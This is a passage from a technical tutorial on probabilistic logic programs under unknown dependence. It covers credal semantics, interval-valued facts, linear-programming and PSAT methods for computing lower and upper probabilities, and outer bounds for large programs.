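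Azzolini and colleagues suggest replacing the strict rule with a weak constraint, which penalizes a combination instead of forbidding it. Each world keeps only the answer sets with the lowest penalty. The world with both snow and a signal failure has only one answer set, which it keeps despite the penalty, so the interval returns to [.20, .44].

Weak constraints can also express preferences between outcomes. Penalizing `nq` removes the answer set {b, nq}, so `q` has probability exactly .44. Penalizing `q` removes {b, q}, so the probability is exactly .20. Azzolini and colleagues proved that adding weak constraints never widens an interval, but it doesn't always reduce it to a point. In one of their examples, there are two papers to assign and three reviewers, who accept an invitation with probabilities .6, .7 and .8. The constraints favour assignments where every paper is reviewed, no paper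 goes to all three reviewers, and workloads are equal. The probability that some reviewer gets fewer than two papers is between .336 and .788. This always happens if all three accept, which has probability .336. If exactly two accept, they could take one paper each or both review both papers, and the constraints rank these options equally.

Narrowing the interval in this way assumes that the preferred outcome always occurs. That is reasonable when software optimises the assignment, but not for a train in the snow, where nothing selects the lowest-penalty outcome. Weak constraints also don't resolve unknown dependence. If the dependence between `a` and `b` is unknown, penalising `nq` still gives an interval, [.30, .50], shown in the bottom row of the table.

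### What open rules can and cannot express

Cozman and Mauá proved that the lower probabilities from the credal semantics are always infinitely monotone Choquet capacities. For two statements A and B, this means that

lower P(A or B) ≥ lower P(A) + lower P(B) − lower P(A and B),

and similar inequalities hold for any number of statements. For a single distribution, the two sides are equal. Mauá and Cozman later proved the converse, that some program produces any given lower probability with this property.

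Unknown dependence between facts can violate the inequality. Suppose the two switches from earlier are each on with probability .5. The probability that at least one is on is lowest, at .5, when they always move together. The lower probability that both are on is 0. The inequality would require .5 ≥ .5 + .5 − 0, which is false. So no set of independent facts and open rules can represent all the distributions with these two marginals, and representing unknown dependence requires a different kind of language.

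Open rules also make exact computation harder in the worst case. If each world has one answer set, as in programs without negation in a cycle, the problem is complete for PP, the class of problems that amount to deciding whether more than half of a huge number of possibilities pass an easy test. With several answer sets per world, the test can be as hard as an NP problem, so the class becomes PP^NP. The class is one level higher for programs that freely combine negation with "or" in rule heads. Azzolini and colleagues showed that weak constraints don't raise the class above PP^NP, provided no two statements joined by "or" in a head depend on each other in a cycle.

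### Probabilities known only within limits

In dPASP, the system of Geh and colleagues, a user can write `[0.2, 0.7]::f` for a fact whose probability is between .2 and .7. In the train example, let `a` have a probability between .1 and .3 and `b` between .2 and .4. The lower probability of `q` is .10, and the upper probability is 1 − .7 × .6 = .58. To find such bounds, dPASP writes the query's probability as a polynomial in the unknown values and searches for its minimum and maximum. Without evidence, the minimum and maximum always occur at the ends of the intervals, because the polynomial is linear in each value when the others stay fixed. dPASP lists every world and every answer set, so it can only handle programs with few uncertain facts.

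Users can also choose a maximum-entropy semantics, which splits each world's probability evenly among its answer sets. For the original train program, this gives a single probability of .32. In a test on 10,000 images of digits, Geh and colleagues combined two classifiers that sometimes disagreed. Choosing the digit with the highest upper probability was right 89.99% of the time, compared with 89.73% for the even split, a difference of 26 images.

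The facts are still independent in all these calculations. If two switches are each on with a probability between .4 and .6, the probability that exactly one is on is between .48 and .52 under independence. If their dependence is unknown, the interval is still [0, 1]. Making the marginals less precise therefore does not protect against a false independence assumption.

The variable in `[0.4,0.6]::on(X)` stands for any switch, and each switch gets its own unknown probability. But the switches may come from the same factory and share a single unknown value p. With two switches, the probability that exactly one is on is then 2p(1 − p), which ranges from .48 at the ends of the interval to .50 in the middle, at p = .5. Mauá and Cozman leave such shared values to future work, since checking only the ends of the intervals is no longer enough.

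Some knowledge doesn't fit into intervals at all. Mauá and Cozman therefore also allow letters for unknown probabilities, with linear inequalities between them:

```
P1::win ; P2::draw ; P3::lose :- P1 > P2, P1 > P3.
```

This means a team is more likely to win than to draw, and more likely to win than to lose. Separate intervals for the three results would leave out part of this information, as with the urn that holds as many green balls as blue ones.

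Mauá and Cozman also proved that interval-valued facts are enough to represent any credal set with a finite number of extreme points. This includes sets that come from unknown dependence. The two switches, for instance, need only one fact about which nothing is known:

```
[0,1]::same.
0.5::s1.
s2 :- same, s1.
s2 :- not same, not s1.
```

Whatever the probability of `same`, the second switch is on half the time, and both are on with a probability between 0 and .5. Replacing the first line with the open rule `same ; differ` would be a mistake, because an open rule can be resolved differently depending on `s1`, so the second switch could be on with any probability from 0 to 1. The interval-valued fact prevents this because it is independent of `s1`.

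For larger programs, the general construction needs a separate atom for each extreme point, and there may be exponentially many extreme points. Using inequalities can avoid listing them, but the worst-case complexity is still NP^PP, because a computer has to find the right extreme values as well as add up the probabilities of the worlds.

### Dependence left open between all facts

*PrASP Report* (Nickles, 2016) describes in detail PrASP, a system in which probabilities can be attached to facts, rules or whole formulas. A program stands for every distribution over answer sets that matches these probabilities. For example, if a program specifies only that two coins each land heads with probability .5, the probability that both land heads can be anywhere between 0 and .5. By default, PrASP reports only .25, because it generates a few random distributions that fit the program and uses one that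 spreads probability fairly evenly. To see the interval, the user has to set the option `--intervalresults`.

The treatment of independence is less clear. Nickles writes in one place that PrASP leaves dependence unspecified by default, and in another that it treats facts with no logical connection as independent unless the user sets `--noautoindeps`. Anyone who wants bounds without independence should set both options. If dependence and the open rule are both unrestricted, the train program has the interval [.20, .50]. Users can also declare particular facts independent, which is much like putting them in different choice spaces.

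In PrASP, the probability on a rule is the probability that its body is false or its head is true, not the probability of the head given the body. Suppose a player wins with probability .3, and the program contains the line `[0.8] happy :- win`. The line gives probability .8 to the statement "the player doesn't win or is happy", so the player wins without being happy with probability .2, and wins and is happy with probability .1. The probability of being happy given a win is then only 1/3. To make it .8, the user has to write `[0.8|win] happy`.

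Nickles also warns against combining values from the intervals of different queries. For the two coins, "both heads" can have probability .5 and "exactly one head" can have probability 1, but not under the same distribution. This warning applies to every language that returns lower and upper probabilities.

Databases with uncertain records raise the same problem. Flesca, Furfaro and Parisi (2013), in *Consistency Checking and Querying in Probabilistic Databases under Integrity Constraints*, consider three records for one hotel, two for standard rooms priced at 120 and one for a suite priced at 70. A constraint requires that no standard room cost more than a suite, so the suite record can't be true if either of the others is. The query is whether both standard-room records are true.

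| First standard room | Suite | Second standard room | Probability of both standard rooms | Independence, ignoring the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .75 | .50 | .50 | no distribution fits | .375 |
| .50 | .50 | .50 | .50 | .25 |
| .50 | .25 | .50 | [.25, .50] | .25 |

In the top row, the first standard room and the suite exclude each other, but their probabilities add up to more than 1. In the middle row, the suite record is true half the time, so both standard-room records must be true throughout the other half. In the bottom row, the constraint leaves an interval narrower than the [0, .50] that would hold without it. So a constraint can narrow an interval, reduce it to a point, or rule out the stated probabilities. Flesca and colleagues showed that checking whether the stated probabilities are possible is NP-complete in general, but easy when the conflicts between records form certain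 tree-like or ring-like patterns.

Credal choice logic can express the same constraint with overlapping alternatives. One alternative contains the first standard room, the suite and an atom for selecting neither. Another contains the second standard room, the suite and a different atom for selecting neither. The suite belongs to both alternatives, so selecting it excludes both standard rooms.

In the annotated programs that Ng and Subrahmanian introduced in 1992, before any of these systems, each condition carries an interval, and an "and" under ignorance combines two intervals using the earlier bounds for two events. This is fast, but it ignores the facts that conditions share. Suppose `a` and `b` each have probability .5, `f` means "a and b", and `g` means "a and not b". Both `f` and `g` get the interval [0, .5], so "f or g" gets [0, 1]. But "f or g" is equivalent to `a`, whose probability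 is exactly .5, so the step-by-step method gives only an outer bound.

Lukasiewicz's 1998 programs avoid this by working with whole distributions. Their rules are conditional constraints, which limit the probability of the head given the body. Praline, the language of Wang and colleagues, also accepts conditional probabilities, as in their heart disease example. Logical credal networks, a formalism from 2022, go further and allow bounds on the probability of almost any logical formula, with or without a condition. They also derive some independences from how the formulas are connected, so they don't leave all dependence unspecified.

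### Evidence that fits several outcomes

Sometimes the evidence narrows down the outcome without identifying it. An image classifier may recognise a passenger vehicle but not its make. Azzolini, Riguzzi and Swift's *Integrating Belief Domains into Probabilistic Logic Programs* (2025) handles such cases with belief functions, which can assign probability to a set of outcomes without dividing it among them. In the paper's example, 30% of the balls in an urn are red, 10% are blue, and 60% are either blue or yellow. Drawing a blue ball has a belief of .10, the total probability of the evidence that guarantees it, and a plausibility of .70, the total for all evidence consistent with it.

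These are lower and upper probabilities of the same kind as in the train example. Mauá and Cozman's construction turns the urn into an answer set program:

```
0.3::m1 ; 0.1::m2 ; 0.6::m3.
red :- m1.
blue :- m2.
blue ; yellow :- m3.
```

Under the credal semantics, `blue` has the interval [.10, .70]. The translation is useful because the published method for combining evidence can give intervals that are too wide. Azzolini, Riguzzi and Swift add an independent second urn, in which an orange ball has probability exactly .3, and ask for the probability of a blue ball from the first urn or an orange one from the second. They report [.19, .97]. But the probability of getting neither is between .3 × .7 = .21 and .9 × .7 = .63, so the exact interval is [.37, .79].

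The extra width comes from splitting the query into cases and adding up their bounds. The lower bound uses a belief of .1 for the cases with a blue ball and .3 for the case without one. It leaves out the remaining .6, for balls that are blue or yellow, even though each of these balls is certainly either blue or not blue. The proof that splitting is harmless assumes that the beliefs in a statement and its negation add up to 1, but here they add up to .4.

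### Comparing the languages

The table compares what a user has to supply, what each language takes for granted, and what it returns.

| Language | What the user states | What it assumes | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credal choice logic | exact marginals, acyclic rules, groups of alternatives | independence between groups | an interval |
| Answer set programs with credal semantics | exact probabilities, rules that may leave conclusions open | independent facts, an answer set in every world | an interval |
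| The same with weak constraints | costs of unwanted outcomes as well | that the cheapest outcome always occurs | an interval that is no wider, sometimes a point |
| dPASP and parameterised choices | limits on probabilities or inequalities between them | independent facts or choices | an interval, or in dPASP a single number on request |
| PrASP | probabilities of formulas, any known independences | nothing further about dependence, with the right options | a single number by default, an interval on request |
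| Databases under constraints | marginals of records, forbidden combinations | nothing further about dependence | an interval, or the finding that no distribution fits |
| Logical credal networks | bounds on formulas, with or without conditions | independences that follow from the structure | an interval |
| Belief functions in logic programs | probabilities of sets of outcomes | independence between sources of evidence | belief and plausibility, sometimes too far apart |

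## Computing the exact lower and upper probability of a query

The interval [.20, .50] for Andrea meeting her friends came from counting working days by hand. Linear programming computes such intervals automatically if all the alternatives are in one choice space. It also produces a short proof that each bound is correct.

### One unknown per world

Putting all three of Andrea's alternatives in one choice space gives eight worlds. We give each world an unknown probability whose subscript lists the facts true in that world. For example, x_rc is the probability that it rains and she has the car but doesn't work late, and x_0 is the probability that none of the three is true. She meets her friends only in that last world, so the lower probability of `h` is the solution to the following problem.

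```
minimise     x_0
subject to   x_r + x_rc + x_rw + x_rcw = .1     (rain)
             x_c + x_rc + x_cw + x_rcw = .5     (car)
             x_w + x_rw + x_cw + x_rcw = .2     (late work)
             the sum of all eight unknowns = 1
             no unknown is negative
```

The minimum is .20. Maximising x_0 under the same constraints gives .50. For any other query, the objective is the sum of the unknowns for the worlds where that query is true, and the constraints stay the same. The program's rules are needed only to find these worlds.

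Van der Gaag (2013), in *Computing Probability Intervals Under Independency Constraints*, sets up the same linear program for arbitrary statements and notes that the program can also include limits on probabilities and conditional probabilities. If `a` has probability q given `b`, the constraint is P(a and b) − q × P(b) = 0, which is linear. These constraints can express partial knowledge that no grouping into choice spaces can, for example that rain doesn't make Andrea less likely to take the car. That adds the constraint x_rc + x_rcw ≥ .05, which narrows the interval for `h` from [.20, .50] to [.25, .50] if everything else stays open.

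### Formulas for "and" and "or"

Some queries don't need a linear program. If n facts come from different alternatives that share no atoms, and their probabilities are p_1, …, p_n, then

max(0, p_1 + … + p_n − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all of them) ≤ min(p_1, …, p_n)

max(p_1, …, p_n) ≤ P(at least one) ≤ min(1, p_1 + … + p_n)

These are the Fréchet bounds. With two facts, the first line is the rule from the two-urn example. Each bound is the probability under some joint distribution, so both bounds are exact. Since `h` means "no rain, no car and no late work", its lower probability is .9 + .5 + .8 − 2 = .20, and its upper probability is the smallest of these three probabilities, .50.

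The table applies the formulas to ten facts with equal probabilities.

| Query | Each fact | Independence answer | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| all ten are true | .99 | .904 | [.90, .99] |
| all ten are true | .90 | .349 | [0, .90] |
| at least one is true | .01 | .096 | [.01, .10] |
| at least one is true | .10 | .651 | [.10, 1] |

The first and third rows describe the same situation, ten parts that each fail with probability .01. If the parts fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is .096, close to the upper bound. If they tend to fail together, for instance because they overheat on the same days, the chance could be as low as .01.

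Applying the formulas one step at a time can give intervals that are too wide, as in the annotated programs of Ng and Subrahmanian. For example, the query "at least two of rain, car and late work" is an "or" of three pairs, whose upper probabilities are .10 for rain and car, .10 for rain and late work, and .20 for car and late work. Adding these gives .40, but the linear program gives .30.

### Proving that a bound is right

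Every linear program has a companion called its dual, and the dual's solution serves as a proof. Write [a] for a number that is 1 in worlds where `a` is true and 0 in all others. Then in each of Andrea's eight worlds,

[h] ≥ [no rain] + [no car] + [not late] − 2.

If all three conditions hold, both sides are 1. Otherwise at most two of them hold, so the right side is at most 0. The inequality therefore still holds when both sides are averaged over the worlds, under any joint distribution. The average of [a] is the probability of `a`, so P(h) ≥ .9 + .5 + .8 − 2 = .20. She never meets her friends when she has the car, so [h] ≤ [no car] in every world, and averaging gives P(h) ≤ .50.

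In general, the dual for the lower probability of a query Q looks for a constant y_0 and a weight y_a for each atom, positive or negative, such that

y_0 + Σ y_a [a] ≤ [Q] in every world,

and among all such weights it picks those that make y_0 + Σ y_a μ(a) as large as possible, where μ(a) is the marginal of `a`. Any weights that satisfy the inequality give a valid lower bound. By the duality theorem of linear programming, the best weights give exactly the lower probability. The upper probability works the same way with the inequality reversed. For "at least two of rain, car and late work", the best inequality is [at least two] ≤ [rain] + [late], since any two of the three must include rain or late work. It gives the bound of .1 + .2 = .30.

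Anyone can therefore check the exact answer without trusting the software. The answer comes with a distribution that has the right marginals and gives the query a probability of .20, which shows that the lower probability is at most .20, and with the inequality, which shows that it is at least .20. The distribution is quick to check, but checking the inequality may be slow in a large program because it has to hold in every world.

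The inequality is about worlds, not probabilities, so it remains true if the marginals change. If the probability of rain rises from .10 to .15, the same inequalities give P(h) ≥ .15 and P(h) ≤ .50. The upper bound depends only on the marginal for the car. Another inequality may give a tighter bound for the new marginals, but the bound from the old inequality is still correct.

The bounds can also be read in terms of bets, an interpretation that goes back to Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s. Finger (2019), in *Quantitative Logic Reasoning*, explains that a set of betting prices agrees with some joint distribution exactly when it allows no Dutch book, a combination of bets that guarantees a profit. Suppose a bookmaker buys and sells tickets that pay 1 if a statement is true, at prices of .90 for no rain, .50 for no car, .80 for not late and .15 for `h`. A customer who sells one ticket on each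 of the first three and buys one on `h` takes in 2.20 − .15 = 2.05. If all three conditions hold, the customer pays out 3 and collects 1. Otherwise the customer pays out at most 2. Either way, the profit is at least .05, the gap between the price of `h` and its lower probability.

### Why a few worlds are enough

A program with n yes-or-no alternatives has 2^n worlds, so thirty alternatives give over a billion unknown probabilities, but almost all of them can be 0. If k yes-or-no facts have marginals, there are k + 1 equations, one for each marginal and one that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Some distribution with at most k + 1 worlds of nonzero probability then attains the lower probability of the query, and another attains the upper probability.

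To see why, suppose a distribution gives positive probability to more than k + 1 worlds. There are then more unknowns than equations, so we can move probability between these worlds without changing any marginal. Either this move or its reverse doesn't raise the probability of the query. We move in that direction until one of the worlds reaches 0, then repeat with the remaining worlds. The process ends with at most k + 1 worlds and a query probability no higher than at the start. Andrea has three marginals, so the limit is four worlds, and the distributions shown earlier for .20 and .50 each use four. For the two urns, each with three colours, the limit is five, and the two extreme procedures use five outcomes.

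Column generation exploits this by working with a small set of worlds and adding others only when they help. The name refers to the table of constraints, in which each world is a column. *Column Generation with Domain-Independent Dynamic Programming* (2025) describes it as a general method for problems with too many columns to write down, such as choosing among all possible routes or work schedules. Each round has two steps:

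1. Solve the linear program for the current worlds, along with its dual. The dual gives an inequality that holds in these worlds but perhaps not in others.
2. Search all worlds for one that breaks the inequality. If there is one, add it and repeat. If there is none, the inequality is a proof and the current value is exact.

To compute the lower probability of `h` with this method, we can easily get a first distribution by nesting the conditions. "No rain" has the highest probability, so we let "not late" hold only on dry days, and "no car" only on dry days without late work. This gives four worlds with probabilities .5, .3, .1 and .1.

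| Round | Worlds in use | Lowest P(h) | Inequality from the dual | A world that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | .50 | [h] ≥ [no car] | dry, no car, late |
| 2 | 5 | .40 | [h] ≥ [no car] + [not late] − [no rain] | rain, no car, not late |
| 3 | 6 | .20 | [h] ≥ [no rain] + [no car] + [not late] − 2 | none |

The method did not need the other two worlds, and in a program with a billion worlds it may need only a few hundred. Stopping early is risky, however, because an intermediate value may not be a bound. After round 2, .40 is the probability of `h` under one permitted distribution, but it is not a lower bound, and reporting it as one would make the interval look much narrower than it is.

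The second step is itself a search problem. Finger translates the inequality into a logical formula, adds the formulas that every world must satisfy, and gives the result to a SAT solver, a program that looks for an assignment of true and false that satisfies a formula. Modern SAT solvers are very fast on many practical problems. Finger also points out that the number of rounds can in principle grow exponentially with the number of marginals.

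Outside logic, *A Primal Perspective on Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) finds worst-case distributions for decisions under uncertainty with the same two steps. It alternates between solving a linear program over the current scenarios and searching for a new scenario that would make the outcome worse.

### Probabilistic satisfiability

Probabilistic satisfiability (PSAT) is the problem of deciding whether some joint distribution gives each of several formulas its stated probability. George Boole posed it in 1854, and others rediscovered it several times before Nils Nilsson introduced it to artificial intelligence in 1986. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved in 1988 that it is NP-complete. The linear program for a query is a case of what Hansen and Jaumard, in *Probabilistic satisfiability and decomposition*, call the optimisation version of PSAT, which is to find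 the best bounds on the probability of one more formula.

*Probabilistic Satisfiability*, by Finger and De Bona, gives an example with three friends. At least two of them are at the bar every night, yet each claims to be there on only 60% of nights. These claims can't all be true, because the three probabilities must add up to at least 2, but they add up to 1.8. The argument again uses an inequality that holds in every world, here to show that no distribution matches the three claims.

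Their solver first ignores the formulas that must always be true and finds any distribution with the right marginals. It then uses column generation to reduce the total probability of the worlds that violate those formulas. If the total reaches 0, the remaining distribution is a solution. If it gets stuck above 0, there is none. (The printed run for the three friends stops one step early. Adding the world where only the first and third friends are present would lower the total from .4 to .2. But .2 is as low as it gets, so the verdict is right.)

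In 1991, *Column Generation Methods for Probabilistic Logic* reported exact solutions to problems with up to 140 variables and 300 clauses, where a clause is an "or" of facts and negated facts. Twenty years later, Finger and De Bona solved a satisfiable problem with 400 variables, 400 clauses and 50 probabilities in 0.76 seconds, and an unsatisfiable one with 200 variables, 800 clauses and 100 probabilities in 29.4 seconds. Both were random problems from the easy regions. The hardest random problems had about 3.9 clauses per variable, where problems change from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable. Translating the whole problem into a single SAT formula worked much worse and was almost impractical with only six probabilities.

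The successor to that solver, *psat-minisat*, is free to download, but its latest version, 1.2 (Finger, 2013), is over a decade old. No new solver dedicated to PSAT seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. *Solving Satisfiability Modulo Counting Exactly with Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) covers a problem with a similar name, but there the distributions are known and the solver looks for a truth assignment that meets conditions on them, whereas in PSAT the distribution is unknown. Anyone starting today could combine a current linear programming library with a current SAT solver or, for up to about fifteen yes-or-no alternatives, list every world (32,768 for fifteen alternatives).

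### From program to PSAT

Antonucci and Facchini compute intervals for programs with one choice space by repeatedly using a PSAT solver to check whether the query can have a particular probability α.

The first step is to turn the rules into a formula. In an acyclic program, a derived statement is true exactly when the body of at least one of its rules is true, so Andrea's rules become "`p` if and only if `r` or `c`" and "`h` if and only if not `p` and not `w`". Next, each alternative becomes the condition that exactly one of its members is true. Antonucci and Facchini write this condition with the exclusive "or" symbol, but many programming tools define exclusive "or" for three or more inputs as "an odd number are true". An implementation using that definition would allow a ball to be red, green and blue at once. The rules and alternatives together get probability 1, each atomic choice gets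 its marginal, and the query gets probability α.

In the input format of psat-minisat, the question whether Andrea can meet her friends with probability .30 looks like this:

```
p pcnf 5 6 4 2
a 1 0.10
a 2 0.50
a 3 0.20
a 4 0.30
-1 5 0
-2 5 0
1 2 -5 0
-4 -5 0
-4 -3 0
4 5 3 0
```

The top line gives the numbers of variables (five), clauses (six), probabilities (four) and decimal places (two). Variables 1 to 5 are rain, car, late work, `h` and `p`. The lines starting with `a` give the probabilities, and the last of these lines contains α. The other lines are clauses, with a minus sign for "not" and a 0 at the end. For example, `-1 5 0` means "no rain, or she visits her parents". The minus sign makes the atoms `nr`, `nc` and `nw` unnecessary. The method requires probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, so testing α = 0 requires deleting the line for variable 4 and adding the clause `-4 0`.

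A solution exists for .30 because it lies between .20 and .50. In general, a solution exists exactly when α is in the interval, because mixtures of the two extreme distributions produce every value in between, as with the urns.

### Finding the ends by bisection

If the answer for some α is no, α could be too low or too high, and the solver does not indicate which. Bisection, which halves the range at every step, therefore needs a starting value m known to be inside the interval. A "no" then means that α is too low if it is below m and too high if it is above m.

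If no two alternatives share an atom, the independence answer is an upper bound on the lower probability. For Andrea it is .36, so her lower probability is between 0 and .36. The call at the midpoint, .18, returns "no", which leaves .18 to .36. The call at the next midpoint, .27, returns "yes", which leaves .18 to .27. The calls at .225 and .2025 also return "yes", so after four calls her lower probability is between .18 and .2025.

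Locating the lower probability within .001 takes nine calls, because .36 / 2^9 is about .0007. The upper probability is between .36 and 1, so locating it takes ten, for a total of 19. Ten calls for each end are enough for any starting value, since 1 / 2^10 is less than .001. Reporting the last "no" on each side gives an interval that is certain to contain the exact one and at most .001 too wide at each end.

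If the user only needs to know whether the interval is on one side of a threshold, one solver call is enough. For a threshold of .6, the call shows that `h` can't have probability .6. Since .36 is in the interval, the whole interval must be below .6.

When alternatives overlap, the probability computed by assuming independence may fall outside the interval, because independent choices can be incoherent. Antonucci and Facchini suggest using ProbLog with adjusted probabilities. The program treats each copy of a shared atom as a separate choice, adds rules that detect when copies disagree, and computes the query's probability given that they all agree. Conditioning on agreement changes the marginals, so the input probabilities must be chosen to give the correct marginals after conditioning.

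In the hotel database from earlier, the suite has probability .25 and belongs to both alternatives. Each alternative also contains one standard room, with probability .50, and an atom for "neither". If each alternative selects the suite independently with probability .25, they both select it with probability .0625 and both reject it with probability .5625. Given that they agree, the suite's probability is .0625 / .625 = .10, which is too low. Raising the selection probability in each alternative to about .366 brings it to .25. If two thirds of the remaining probability in each alternative goes to the standard room, its marginal is .50, as required. The probability of both standard rooms is then .75 × 2/3 × 2/3 = .33, which is inside the exact interval of [.25, .50].

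Antonucci and Facchini don't describe how to find the adjusted inputs. A standard method, iterative proportional fitting, rescales the alternatives one after another until all the marginals are right. A simpler way to get a starting value is to run the PSAT solver once without a probability for the query. If the marginals are possible, the solver returns a distribution over a small number of worlds, and the total probability of the worlds where the query is true lies in the interval. If the marginals are impossible, as with the three night guards, this first call detects that.

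Bisection also repeats a lot of work, because each of the 19 solver calls for Andrea is a complete run of column generation. Minimising and maximising the query's probability directly takes only two runs and gives the exact bounds, along with the inequalities that prove them. However, bisection works even with a solver that can only return yes or no.

### Several choice spaces

Antonucci and Facchini present inference as a linear program for any number of choice spaces, but their translation to PSAT covers only one space. With more than one, the probability of a world is a product of unknowns, one from each space, so the objective is no longer linear.

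It does stay linear if only one of the spaces is imprecise, meaning that it has more than one possible distribution. A space with a single alternative is always precise. For each selection s from the imprecise space, let q(s) be the probability that the query is true given s, computed from the known distributions of the other spaces. Then

P(Q) = Σ q(s) × P(s),

where the q(s) are constants and only the P(s) are unknown. When late work has its own choice space, q(s) is .8 if s is "no rain, no car" and 0 for the other three selections, which gives the earlier interval of [.32, .40] for `h`. The constants themselves come from ordinary inference with independent choices, so a system like ProbLog can compute them.

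The running example of Wang and colleagues also has this form, although their method handles it as a general non-linear problem. The query is whether a path exists through a network. Every path starts with a link of probability .6 and then takes one of two branches. One branch is link A followed by a link of probability .7, and the other is link B followed by a link of probability .8. A and B each have probability .6, and they depend on each other in a partly unknown way through a third link, C, which also has probability .6. If C exists, A has probability .80 and B has probability .83. Everything else is independent.

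Let b be the probability that A and B both exist. If both do, there is a path with probability .6 × (1 − .3 × .2) = .564. If only A exists, the figure is .6 × .7 = .42, and if only B does, .6 × .8 = .48. This gives

P(path) = .564b + .42(.6 − b) + .48(.6 − b) = .54 − .336b.

To find the range of b, apply the Fréchet bounds separately to the cases with and without C. Where C exists, A accounts for .48 of the .60 and B for .498, so their overlap is between .378 and .48. Where C is missing, A accounts for .12 of the .40 and B for .102, so their overlap is between 0 and .102. Adding these ranges puts b between .378 and .582, so the probability of a path is between .344 and .413. Wang and colleagues report [.34, .42]. If A and B were independent, b would be .36 and the probability of a path would be .419, just above the exact interval.

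With two imprecise spaces, a search can get stuck. Take the two pairs of switches from earlier, each pair with its own choice space. Let s be the probability that the first pair match and t the probability that the second pair match, where both s and t can be anything from 0 to 1. A machine works if both pairs match. If neither pair matches, it works with probability .8, and otherwise it doesn't work. The probability that it works is

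st + .8(1 − s)(1 − t).

The upper probability is 1, reached when both pairs always match. A search that starts at s = t = 0, where the value is .8, and improves one space at a time does not find it. Raising either s or t alone lowers the value, so the search stops and returns an upper probability of .8.

The objective is linear in each space's distribution when the distributions in the other spaces are fixed. Both ends of the interval therefore occur where every space's distribution is an extreme point of its credal set. If all but one of the imprecise spaces have few extreme points, one can enumerate every combination of those points and solve a linear program over the remaining space for each combination. Andrea's space for rain and the car has only two extreme points. With many large spaces, the options are a non-linear solver or an outer bound.

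### How hard the problem is

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that is quick to check. PSAT is in NP because a list of at most k + 1 worlds with their probabilities is such a proof. PSAT is also at least as hard as any problem in NP, because ordinary satisfiability is the special case where all the stated probabilities are 1. PSAT stays this hard even if every clause has at most two members, although ordinary satisfiability is easy in that case.

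Assuming independence makes the problem harder in theory. The decision problem is complete for PP, which contains NP, when the facts are independent. It is in NP when there is one choice space, because a few worlds are enough to settle whether the query can have probability α. Using the independence answer as the starting value for bisection may therefore mean solving a harder problem first, which is another reason to take the starting value from the PSAT solver. The problem remains in NP for any fixed number of choice spaces, because a few worlds from each space still give a manageable number of combinations. This advantage disappears when the number of spaces can grow with the program, since a program in which every alternative has its own space is an independent one.

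No known algorithm solves every NP-complete problem in polynomial time, and whether one exists, the P versus NP question, is still open, as Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) confirms. Older papers often also assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that such problems take exponential time. Lance Fortnow's Computational Complexity blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with an algorithm that solves satisfiability in less than exponential time. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains another refutation. Neither refutation makes PSAT solvers faster in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every possibility on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory.

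The structure of a program matters more in practice. Suppose a program has a chain of thirty rules, each of which combines the previous conclusion with one new fact. There are 31 facts and about two billion worlds. But each rule involves only three statements, and only four combinations of their truth values are possible. A linear program can therefore use one unknown for each combination, or 120 in total, with constraints that give a conclusion the same probability in both rules that share it. Its bounds are the same as those from a linear program with one unknown for each world. *Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2025) proves a general version of this result. The method divides the variables into overlapping groups arranged in a tree, and the computation grows exponentially only with the size of the largest group.

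Van der Gaag's method uses a similar tree and assumes that groups are independent once the statements they share are known. Hansen and Jaumard note that it yields the same bounds as PSAT, which does not make this assumption. In Andrea's program, one group contains rain, the car and the visit to her parents, and the other contains the visit, late work and `h`. The interval stays at [.20, .50] if we assume that late work is independent of rain and the car among days with a visit and among days without one. It narrows to [.32, .40] only under the stronger assumption that late work is independent of rain and the car over all days.

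## Bounding queries in large programs

A program with thousands of facts is usually too large for the exact methods, especially if several of its choice spaces are imprecise. We can still compute an outer bound, an interval that contains the exact one but may be wider. Some outer bounds need only additions and multiplications and can be very loose. Others come with a guarantee of how close they are to the exact interval.

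### Adding up bounds world by world

For programs with more than one choice space, Antonucci and Facchini suggest finding the lowest probability of each world separately, by multiplying the lowest probabilities of its selections, one from each choice space. Summing these products over the worlds where the query is true gives a lower bound on the query's lower probability. Doing the same with the highest probabilities gives an upper bound on its upper probability.

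The query "Andrea visits her parents" doesn't depend on late work, so with rain and the car in one choice space, only three selections matter.

| Selection | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| rain, car | 0 | .10 |
| rain, no car | 0 | .10 |
| no rain, car | .40 | .50 |
| **Sum** | **.40** | **.70** |
| **Exact interval** | **.50** | **.60** |

The sum of the lowest values is too low because no single distribution produces all three. The first is 0 only if rain and the car never coincide, and the other two reach their minimum only if she has the car on every rainy day. Antonucci and Facchini illustrate the method with `h`, which is true in just one world, so the sum has only one term and they get the exact interval, [.32, .40].

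Bounding the query's negation as well often helps. Andrea stays away from her parents only if there is no rain and no car, which has a probability between .40 and .50. The probability that she visits them is therefore between .50 and .60, and these bounds are exact.

This doesn't help if the query and its negation are both true in many worlds. Suppose ten facts share a choice space, each has probability .9, and the query is whether at least five are true. On average nine are true, so the query is false with probability at most 1/6, and the exact interval is [.83, 1]. But each world taken alone can have probability 0, and each of the 386 worlds with fewer than five true facts can have probability .1, so the sums for the query and for its negation both give [0, 1]. The method avoids the non-linear optimisation, but it still has to go through all the worlds, and their number grows exponentially.

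### Splitting a program into parts

Declared independences often let us split a program and bound each part exactly. Suppose ten sites have two sensors each, every sensor works with probability .9, and only sensors at the same site may depend on each other. The probability that a site is covered, meaning at least one of its sensors works, is between .9 and 1. The sites are independent, so the probability that all ten are covered is between .9^10 ≈ .35 and 1. These bounds are exact because all sites can have their lowest probability of coverage at once, or their highest. The program has over a million worlds, but we only had to bound one site and multiply the result across all ten. Adding up the lowest probability of each world in which all sites are covered would give a looser lower bound of .8^10 ≈ .11.

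Multiplying like this is correct only if no choice space affects more than one part. Van der Gaag's tree method allows parts to overlap. Each group of statements has its own linear constraints, and the method passes what these imply about shared statements from each group to its neighbours.

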